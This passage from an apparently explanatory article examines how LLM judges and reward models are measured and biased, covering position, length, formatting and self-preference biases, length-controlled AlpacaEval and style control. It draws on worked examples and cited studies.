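| 1.00 | 0.60 | 80% | 0.60 | 70% |

Validation samples often mix answers from several models, which also hides differences between policies. If a researcher checked an equal number of verdicts on methods A and B from the earlier example, agreement would be 78.5% and kappa 0.57. Even separate figures would give no obvious sign of a problem, at 80% and 0.60 for A and 77% and 0.54 for B. To notice the reversal, the researcher would have to estimate q₁ and q₀ separately for each method. The researcher could then also solve the formula for t, which is how Lee and colleagues correct win-rates.

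### Correlation over pooled answers

Researchers often report the correlation between a judge's scores and reference scores, pooled over all answers to all prompts. This correlation can be high just because the judge scores answers to easy prompts above answers to hard ones. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt deserve 90 and 88, and two answers to a hard prompt deserve 40 and 38. A judge that gives them 88, 90, 38 and 40 has a correlation above 0.99 with the reference but picks the worse answer both times. A win-rate depends only on those picks, because it compares answers to the same prompt.

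Landesberg measured the effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The reference was a set of stored scores, which Landesberg describes as proxies for true quality. Landesberg and Narayan had used GPT-5 as the reference on what appears to be the same data, so the study probably shows how well a judge matches a model's scores rather than people's judgments.

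The pooled correlation between the judge's and the reference's scores was 0.47. It was 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted, which leaves only the differences between answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference's.

The study then tested the judge on a practical task, choosing the best of the four answers. Landesberg measured success by the share of the possible gain that the judge captured:

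$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best choice} - \text{random choice}}$$

Each term is the average reference score of the answers chosen that way. The judge's recovery was 21%, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. One reason was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, which left the choice between them to chance.

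Direct comparison recovered some of the lost information. Asking GPT-5 which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But in a smaller test with four answers per prompt, both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini had lower recovery when comparing every pair than when scoring answers separately.

The choice of test answers can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing the original four answers. Most developers compare versions of a model whose answers differ much less than a good answer and a deliberately bad one, so the lower figures are more relevant to them.

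The gap between pooled and within-prompt correlation isn't specific to GPT-5 or to the stored scores. On a sample of 500 prompts, all five judges, from four model families, had a higher correlation pooled than within prompts. GPT-5.2, the strongest, had a pooled correlation of 0.87, a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69%. Landesberg also tested answers to 512 mathematics problems, with correctness as the reference. The pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%.

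### Verdict-level and system-level agreement

A judge that often picks the wrong answer has low verdict-level agreement, but it can still rank models correctly. System-level agreement measures how closely the judge's ranking of models matches the ranking from human votes. Landesberg accepts that pooled figures can be suitable for ranking models, and criticizes only their use for choosing between answers to the same prompt.

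System-level agreement can be perfect even when verdict-level agreement is poor. Suppose a judge is right only 60% of the time, on wins and losses alike and for every model. Ten models with target win-rates from 30% to 75%, in steps of 5 points, then have proxy win-rates from 46% to 55%, in steps of 1 point. The models are still ranked correctly. But a gap of 1 point takes about 25 times as many prompts to detect as a gap of 5 points, so the judge would be useful only with a very large set of prompts.

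With methods A and B, by contrast, the judge chose the correct answer in 78.5% of comparisons, close to the 81% agreement between two people on MT-Bench, but ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

System-level agreement also depends on which models are in the ranking. A judge that favors one model by 3 points can move it past a model that is 2 points ahead, but not past one that is 30 points ahead. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found in *The Progress Illusion* that AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking over all models, but only 0.20 for pairs less than 2 points apart. They say that recent papers report improvements of about 2 points on this benchmark.

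## Position, length and formatting biases

A judge's error rates can differ between policies because some features of a comparison affect the verdict without making either answer better. An answer's place in the judge's prompt is one such feature, and its length and formatting can be others. To measure a bias of this kind, researchers build pairs of answers that ought to tie and differ in only one feature. Let b be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer with the feature, minus the share on which it picks the other answer. If ties count as half a win, a policy that always has the feature gets this win-rate on such pairs:

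$$w = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{b}{2}$$

When two sets of answers are equally good, a fair judge (b = 0) gives a win-rate of 50%, but a judge with b = 0.4 gives 70%.

### Position and the swapped-order test

An LLM judge that compares two answers may favor the one shown first or the one shown second. A reward model that scores each answer separately can't have this bias. To test an LLM judge, an evaluator shows it the same pair in both orders. The verdict is stable if the judge picks the same answer both times. If it picks whichever answer is shown first both times, the verdict has flipped.

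Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how often this happens on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of harder pairs labelled for objective correctness. They set the judges to choose words without randomness and suppressed built-in reasoning where they could. The table shows the share of pairs whose verdict flipped for eight of their 17 judges, and the average for all 17.

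| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | March 2026 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
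| Average of 17 judges | | 9.9% | 17.3% |

The two best judges rarely flip, even on the harder pairs. But three judges released in March 2026 flipped on more than a tenth of the MT-Bench pairs, so a recent judge isn't necessarily consistent. These models might flip more or less often with reasoning switched on.

Judges flip their verdicts more often on other tasks. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), where judges compared research proposals, ten judges gave stable verdicts on overall quality for 70.6% to 92.5% of pairs, but GPT-4o for only 45%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models and found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama-3-8B. Part of the variation probably comes from how close the answers are in quality, since position matters most when they are similar, according to the survey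 *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

Flips largely cancel in a win-rate if half go to the first slot and half to the second, so a high flip rate doesn't always mean that a judge favors one slot overall. *BayesJudge* (2026) distinguishes one-sided flips from more balanced ones on SummEval, a dataset of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-dependent verdicts, and it picked the second slot in both orders in 794 of them and the first slot in both orders in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such verdicts, with 68 for the second slot and 38 for the first. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on a fairly ordinary 12.3% of pairs, so one test on one task isn't enough to show that a judge has no position bias.

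Rerunning a judge with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest rate of flipped verdicts when the order was swapped, but it was also the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 across repeated runs.

### Turning conflicting verdicts into ties

The usual correction for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. Suppose a judge compares a policy with a baseline on 100 prompts. It picks the policy in both orders on 45 prompts and the baseline in both orders on 35. The other 20 are recorded as ties because it picks whichever answer comes first.

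| Procedure | Policy's win-rate |
|---|---|
| Policy always first | 65% |
| Policy always second | 45% |
| Both orders, conflicts count as half a win | 55% |
| Both orders, conflicts dropped | 56% |
| Both orders, conflicts count as no win | 45% |

Putting the answers in random order also gives 55% on average. It needs only half as many calls to the judge, but the result varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 2 points in this example. Evaluators have to report how they count ties, because giving no credit for ties can make a policy that is ahead of the baseline seem to lose, as in the last row.

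*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports verdict counts that show the effect on real data, using 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human labels and five judges released in 2024 and 2025. In the original order, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first answer 214 times and the second 174 times, with 12 ties, which gives the first answer a win-rate of 55.0%. With both orders and the tie rule, the counts were 180, 166 and 54, which gives 51.8%, compared with 51.6% from the human labels. The other four judges also moved closer to the human figure, and all five ended within a percentage point of it.

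The correction improved single verdicts much less. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the human labels rose only from 66.0% to 66.7%. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive, the tie rule lowered agreement, with GPT-4o falling from 73% to 62%. That drop is partly due to scoring. Soumik counted every tie as an error, although a judge that flips when the order changes has picked the better answer in one of the two orders. A win-rate gives half credit for a tie, so it doesn't fall in the same way.

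The tie rule removes the advantage an answer gets from its slot, but it treats every flipped pair as an even match. In the example with 100 prompts, people might prefer the policy's answer on 16 of the 20 flipped pairs. If the judge's stable verdicts were all correct, the target win-rate would then be 61% instead of 55%. Counting flips as ties pulls win-rates toward 50%, and the pull is stronger for policies whose answers the judge has trouble distinguishing from the baseline's.

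Stable verdicts can also be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges with the JudgeBench labels and found that they were right on only 60–69% of stable pairs and 47–51% of flipped pairs. The result for flipped pairs was almost inevitable, because a flipped verdict is right in exactly one of the two orders. The errors on stable pairs are more worrying, because an evaluator who swaps the order would still accept them.

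Scoring answers one at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the order of the rubric's criteria can still affect the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the criteria changed the top-ranked answer on 15–41% of prompts. This happened even with the judge that had the least average bias, because small shifts in individual scores can change the ranking without favoring any position overall.

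### Why longer answers win

A long answer to the question about the tax form may mention a deadline that the short one leaves out. It may also give the same advice three times. A judge should reward only the deadline, but both make the answer longer. A link between length and winning therefore doesn't prove bias. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to separate these effects by splitting the win-rate into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part due to the amount of information. The analysis attributed the success of longer answers mainly to their extra information. But the same paper mentions an experiment in which GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

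Soumik tested the two possibilities with separate sets of pairs. In 50 pairs, a model had expanded a short answer from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts, so a fair judge should have called a tie. In another 25, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer, complete one, so the longer answer deserved to win.

All five judges recognized the complete answer in 88–100% of the second set. On the first set, the formula at the start of this section gives the longer answers a win-rate of 72% with Llama 3.3 70B, 70% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48% with GPT-4o and 44% with Claude Sonnet 4. Llama and the two Gemini models over-reward length even though they can recognize completeness.

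The set of padded answers is flawed because the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik scored the verdicts by actual length, but the longer answer in those pairs was the unpadded original. With so few pairs, the difference between 48% and 44% could also be chance.

Across 21 judges on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.0103, and they inferred that length bias had fallen sharply since 2023. Because they used a single prompt template, they warn against generalizing. A correlation near zero is also hard to interpret, because an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation if the longer answers in MT-Bench were more complete on average. The three judges that favored longer answers in Soumik's test had correlations below 0.003 in this study, so this measure can miss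 a bias that appears when content is held constant.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked answers from five models and showed a modest preference for length, ranking the longer answer of any two higher 53.7% of the time. Some of the 3.7 points above an even split may well be because the longer answers were better.

Reward models can acquire a length bias during training. Bradley–Terry training rewards any feature that helps predict which answer was chosen, even if that feature was not the reason for the choice. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) compared 17 datasets of answer pairs with preference or benchmark labels. The chosen answers tended to be more verbose in Nectar, whose preferences come from an AI model, and less verbose in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks. A reward model could therefore lower its loss by scoring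 long answers higher if trained on Nectar, or lower if trained on PPE Best-of-K.

A win-rate that only counts verdicts ignores the size of each lead, so it can exaggerate a preference the reward model has learned. If the model adds 0.5 points for every 100 words, an equally good answer with 200 extra words has a win probability of 73% but is counted as the winner every time. Some reward models err in the opposite direction, as Beaver-7B did with its empty answers.

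### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's developers at first chose not to correct for length, because people in the data they analyzed showed a preference for longer answers similar to the LLM judge's. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, model developers could exploit the judge's preference much further than they could have exploited that of human voters. Dubois and colleagues, who published the best-known correction for length in 2024, showed that one extra instruction could greatly change a model's win-rate. GPT-4 Turbo's win-rate against its own standard answers was 64.3% when they told it to answer with as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information.

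Their correction estimates what the win-rate would be if the policy's answers were as long as the baseline's. It starts with a logistic model of the judge's preference on each prompt:

$$P(\text{policy wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\!\big(\Delta / s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

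The model term is the policy's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, Δ is the policy's length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference over all prompts. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so the second thousand extra words matter less than the first. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect for this policy. In the instruction term, γ measures how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and the ψ values let this difficulty affect some models more than others.

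Dubois and colleagues first estimated γ for all 805 prompts from the results of more than 120 models together. They then kept those values fixed and fitted the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change earlier scores. To get the length-controlled win-rate, they set the length term to zero, recalculated the win probability on each prompt and averaged the results.

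In a made-up example with two prompts, a policy has a model term of −0.4 and φ = 1. Its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on the first prompt and half a standard deviation longer on the second.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Length term | tanh(1) = 0.76 | tanh(0.5) = 0.46 |
| Instruction term | 0 | 0.80 |
| Sum | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Win probability | 59% | 70% |
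| Sum without the length term | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| Length-controlled win probability | 40% | 60% |

The ordinary win-rate is the average of 59% and 70%, or about 65%. The length-controlled win-rate is 50%, so on this estimate the policy's whole lead came from length. Like the ordinary win-rate, the length-controlled one is symmetric and gives a model 50% when it is compared with itself.

On the real leaderboard, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6% under the same two instructions. Models with short answers gained most. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about two-thirds as long as the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places. The models that fell furthest in rank were open-source ones trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers exploiting the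 benchmark's length bias, though length bias in the reward models used for training could produce the same pattern.

The ranking also moved closer to Chatbot Arena's human ranking. Over 38 models, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, just above the usual significance threshold. Xu and colleagues found that the correlation is much lower for models that are close together.

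The method assumes that the length term contains only undeserved credit. If a policy's longer answers win because they include useful information, such as a tax form's filing deadline, the regression may attribute those wins to length and remove credit for them. The method also assumes that a given length difference has the same effect on every prompt, although detail is more useful in a tutorial than in a reply to a yes-or-no question.

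The regression also needs the length gap to vary across prompts, because it separates the model term from the length term by comparing prompts where the policy's answers were much longer with prompts where they weren't. If the answers are longer by almost the same amount on every prompt, both terms are nearly constant, and the regression can't separate their effects on the wins. The result then depends heavily on regularization, the penalty that keeps the coefficients small.

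Dubois and colleagues added a weak penalty on φ because, without it, a developer could cheat by cutting off the model's answers on prompts where it performs badly. The correction would then wrongly attribute those losses to length. But controlling for length does not fix weaknesses unrelated to length. In 2024, researchers reached a length-controlled win-rate of 86.5% by giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt.

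### Formatting and tone

Formatting and tone can sway a judge even when both answers are equally long. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied this with Arena-Hard, mostly on versions of the small model Llama-3-8B given different kinds of alignment training. They changed the judge's instructions to ask for separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and an overall preference. They didn't specify how to weigh the five criteria.

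They then compared each criterion's score with the overall score across models. For a panel of four judges, the average correlations were:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The near-perfect figure for style doesn't prove that style caused the overall verdicts. The same judge produced all the scores, and it may have rated an answer's style highly because it already preferred that answer. Better models may also write in a better style. Completeness and correctness were also closely related to the overall score.

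A second experiment is better evidence of cause, because it changed the answers directly. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their best-performing model, introduced one kind of flaw into all of them and measured how much its score fell. The model lost 13% of its score for an error in one important fact per answer, 8% for repetitive vocabulary, 63% for compressed answers and 96% for an obnoxious, sarcastic tone. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model by now. The flaws also weren't equally large, since one false statement can sit in an otherwise good answer while sarcasm affects every sentence. Even so, the judge penalized rudeness about seven times as heavily as a factual error, and few people who need a correct answer would do the same.

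Feuer and colleagues also checked whether judges' preferences match results on tests with known answers. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of such tests. These figures are very uncertain, because with eight models a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with anything from about −0.3 to 0.9. For a broader comparison, the researchers combined 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, safety and instruction following into SOS-Bench, a set of 152,380 test items. They report that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with these measures.

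That result makes a higher win-rate on Arena-Hard weak evidence that a model has become more knowledgeable or safer. It doesn't make the judge's preference wrong, because people also reward things that the tests leave out. Human votes on Chatbot Arena had correlations of only 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench.

Soumik tested newer judges for formatting bias with 50 pairs of texts that had the same content. One version in each pair used Markdown, with headings, lists and bold text, and the other was plain prose. The judges saw every pair in both orders. The table converts the results to the win-rate of the Markdown version, which would be 50% for a judge with no formatting bias.

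| Judge | All topics | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 97.5% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 62.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 67.5% | 27.5% |

For all but Llama, this bias was larger than the one for length. Position bias was much smaller: the favored slot got at most 52% when the two answers were identical. Identical answers are an easy case, though, because the judge can declare a tie.

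Headings and lists may make a mathematical solution easier to follow, so Soumik and a second annotator also compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the five judges chose it on 73–97% of the same pairs, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it on 53%. The two annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests that most pairs had no clear winner. With 60 human verdicts, the 57% can't be distinguished from an even split, but it is well below the rates of the most biased judges.

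One possible correction, telling the judge to reason step by step before it decides, lowered the Markdown win-rate from 88% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 84% to about 75% for Claude Sonnet 4. But the same prompt raised the win-rate of longer answers from 48% to 63% for GPT-4o and from 44% to 53% for Claude Sonnet 4, so a change that reduces one bias can increase another. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, which removes the formatting difference but also any real benefit the formatting gives the reader.

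Evidence from September 2026 suggests that LLM judges differ less in how they assess an answer's attributes than in how much weight they give them. Cao and colleagues had 21 LLM judges choose between answers and also say which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness or empathy. After the researchers excluded two judges with severe position bias, judges that chose different winners still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of an attribute. Agreement was much lower on some of the most important attributes, including factual accuracy, at 64.2%.

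They then used regression to estimate how much each attribute counted toward a judge's overall choices. Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy more heavily than correctness, and Gemma-4-31B weighted instruction-following more heavily than correctness. A policy with a warmer tone could therefore win more often with one judge but not with another, even if both recognize tone and errors equally well. The weights only describe patterns in the choices, and the judges may combine attributes in more complicated ways.

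### Style control and the case against it

Chatbot Arena's leaderboard applies a correction for style to human votes. Called style control, it adds differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \beta_k z_k\Big)$$

Here θ is a model's strength, z_k is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and β_k is the effect of that feature on votes. All models share the same β values, whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model. The leaderboard ranks models by θ alone. Suppose a model beats another in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a sum of 0.41 inside the brackets. If its usual style accounts for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win-rate of 53%.

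The main objection to style control is that people value style too. A reader who prefers a numbered list because it makes a tax form easier to fill in has a real preference, which style control removes. The regression also can't distinguish useful formatting from decoration. If more thorough answers tend to contain more lists, the regression attributes some of the effect of thoroughness to the style coefficient β and so removes it from the ranking.

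Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the ranking is for. The uncorrected ranking is the right one for predicting users' votes, because style is part of what they vote on. But style can also mislead voters about which model gives more accurate or more complete advice. A corrected ranking is probably closer for that purpose, although it still depends on what those voters noticed.

When a judge serves as a proxy for human preference, the best correction for formatting bias would reduce the judge's weight on formatting to the level found in people, not to zero. If a judge picks the Markdown version in 90% of pairs with the same content and people pick it in 57%, leaving the bias alone overstates the human preference by 33 points. Removing the effect of formatting completely would bring the judge to 50%, which understates the preference by 7 points.

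Cao and colleagues tried something similar for all 87 attributes. They kept each judge's attribute judgments but learned new weights from each dataset's reference labels. Average agreement with those labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. In a test on three of the datasets, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256 labels. Some labels came from people and others from AI models or benchmarks, so the result shows that reweighting can bring a judge's choices closer to a chosen standard, which may not be human preference.

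## Judges that favor their own or related models

Even after all answers are converted to the same format, some differences between two policies remain, because the answers come from different models, and one of those models may be the judge. An LLM judge shows self-preference if it favors its own answers more than their quality justifies. It shows family preference if it does the same for answers from related models, usually models from the same developer, such as two sizes of Qwen. Either bias gives the judge different error rates for different policies, so it can reverse the ranking of two methods.

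### Separating bias from quality

A judge that usually picks its own answers may be right, since a strong model often does write the better answer. The bias is only the excess over what a reference, such as human votes, would give on the same comparisons:

$$\text{excess} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{reference}}$$

A judge's excess preference for its own answers is the win-rate it gives them minus the win-rate human voters give them. Suppose a judge compares its answers with another model's on 200 prompts and picks its own on 140, or 70%. If human voters pick the judge's answers on 120 of those prompts, or 60%, the excess is 10 points. Measuring from 50% instead would give 20 points and count deserved wins as bias. If the voters had picked the judge's answers on 150 prompts, the judge would have underrated itself by 5 points, even though it chose its own answers most of the time.

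Many studies compared the scores a judge gave its own answers with the scores it gave other models' answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, point out that this comparison doesn't separate bias from differences in quality. They use gold judgments as a proxy for the answers' actual quality.

Tasks with checkable answers make it easier to tell whether a judge is right to prefer its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it is worse. Models that wrote better answers were also better judges, so a strong judge's preference for its own answers may be partly justified. *Play Favorites* (2025) instead used expert human ratings of more than 5,000 answers to account for quality, and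 still found self-preference in some of its nine judges, including GPT-4o.

Even with a correct reference answer, a test for self-preference can mislead on hard questions. For example, a judge that miscalculates a tax deduction may later choose its own wrong answer over another model's right one because it repeats the mistake. It might choose that wrong answer just as often if a third model had written it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that tests can mistake such errors for self-preference, and estimate that correcting for this could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

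### Measurements from 2026

"Self-preference of AI judges", a September 30, 2026 analysis by the team behind Chatbot Arena, compared AI judges' choices with human votes. Han and Kim report that twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from that year, including some where the judge had written one of the answers. Most judges favored their own answers and those of sibling models. The judges also agreed with one another far more often than with the voters.

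That last result makes an excess over human votes harder to interpret. If all LLM judges reward headings more than people do, a judge whose own answers contain many headings will favor those answers more than people do, even if it rewards headings equally in every model's answers. Using other judges as the reference removes the preferences that all judges share, but it can't show which judge agrees more with people.

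*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) took this second approach. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed the same answer. Moving up one position means beating one more of the seven competitors, which adds 14.3 points of win-rate, and the table uses this to convert the results.

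| Judge | Win-rate of its own answers, by its own ranking | Win-rate of the same answers, by the other seven judges | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 47.5% | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62.0% | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56.0% | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 85.5% | 13.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 19.8% | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 47.1% | 9.7 |
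| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 50.5% | 9.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14.2% | 4.6 |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answer first less often, but compared with the other judges' rankings, it favored its own answers three times as much as Claude Opus 5 did. The two Qwen models ranked their own answers near the bottom, though still higher than the other judges did.

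Whether a judge appears to favor itself can also depend on whether the comparison uses scores or ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Terra probably marked everyone's answers strictly, so its scores alone would make it look biased against itself.

The average excess was 1.26 positions when Ansari and colleagues removed the scoring criteria, almost the same as with them. In 200 simulated patient consultations, it was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers higher because of real strengths that other judges missed.

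Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated family preference from self-preference by never showing a judge its own answers. They used four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

Their results show how easily quality can pass for bias. The table calculates the preference of the Qwen and Yi judges in two ways.

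| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Win-rate of the family, by its own judge | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Average win-rate of the other three families, by the same judge | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| Average win-rate of the family, by the other three judges | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Difference between families, same judge | 16.0 points | −0.4 points |
| Difference between judges, same family | 7.6 points | 7.6 points |

Comparing how a judge rates different model families makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge neutral, but Qwen had the best answers and Yi the worst. Comparing how different judges rate the same answers avoids this problem and gives the Qwen and Yi judges the same preference for their own family. The Gemma judge's preference was 8.4 points and the Llama judge's was 3.4, and the average across all four judges was 6.7. These figures are partly inflated because the other judges, which serve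 as the reference, each favor their own family at the expense of the rest. Measured against the average of all four judges, the Qwen judge's preference is 5.7 points.

Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against two human annotators with graduate training in language processing. Accounting for which answer the annotators preferred hardly changed the estimated family preference. But the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so they may have missed smaller differences in quality. The judges flipped 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed, and these flips were counted as ties, which can hide a preference. Among pairs with stable verdicts, the average preference was 21 points, but those pairs came disproportionately from the more consistent judges.

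A bias of 6.7 points would matter on many leaderboards. In a May 2026 snapshot of AlpacaEval's top ten, the median gap between neighboring models was 1.09 points. The two figures measure different things, and these model families date from 2024, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of scale.

### Judges that don't favor their own family

Some judges don't favor their own or related models. In Han and Kim's comparison of LLM judges with human votes, Claude Haiku 4.5 favored Anthropic's models less than voters did, and GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's.

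*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored explanations of how parts of a neural network work. The GPT judge gave GPT's descriptions 0.48 out of 1 and ranked them third of four, while the Gemini judge gave them 0.58. On task accuracy, the second measure, each judge scored its own family 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the other judge scored it. The models were further apart than that, so the ranking stayed the same, but a difference of this size could change the ranking of models with closer scores.

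In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges for a dental hygiene coaching system favored models from their own family or models trained on data from a related model. They trained a Granite model and a Qwen model on feedback written by Claude Sonnet 5. The judges included larger Granite and Qwen models, which were related to the trained models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was related to the source of the training data. Two more judges, Gemma and GPT-6.1 Sol, had neither connection. Each judge scored 1,200 responses, and none met the researchers' criterion for favoring its own family or the source of the training data. On correctness, the Qwen judge gave the fully trained Granite model a higher average score (0.857) than the Qwen model (0.821).

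Several limitations weaken these null results. The Granite and Gemma judges gave the top score to more than 80% of responses on correctness and completeness, so any preference would have been hard to detect. Both trained models had also learned from Claude's feedback, so the study could test for a bias toward that source only by checking whether it grew with the amount of training data. No dental hygiene expert graded the responses.

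### Why a judge may favor familiar answers

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, showed that LLM judges can recognize and favor their own text on tasks such as news summarization, as Ansari and colleagues recount. An online discussion of the paper describes how self-preference could also arise without recognition. Suppose one copy of a model answers a subjective multiple-choice question and another copy marks the answer. The second copy has to answer the question itself to mark it, and two copies of one model are more likely to agree than two different models are. The second copy could therefore favor the first copy's answer without recognizing it.

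Hiding authors' names did not reduce self-preference when Ansari and colleagues tested it on 200 of the medical questions. The average self-preference was 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. The judges could still have recognized their own answers from the writing.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the wording of answers to make it harder for judges to recognize their own. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but it returned when they removed more of the stylistic differences between the answers. They suggest that judges can recognize their own text by its meaning as well as its style. Self-preference could also return without recognition, because a judge may still agree with what the answer says. And synonyms make a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, so the initial reduction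 doesn't prove that recognition caused the self-preference.

The second explanation for self-preference is that judges favor text that is predictable to them. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and perplexity measures how poorly it predicts a text on average. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri reported in 2024 that GPT-4 had a clear self-preference, and that LLM judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity because it generated them by choosing words to which it assigned high probability.

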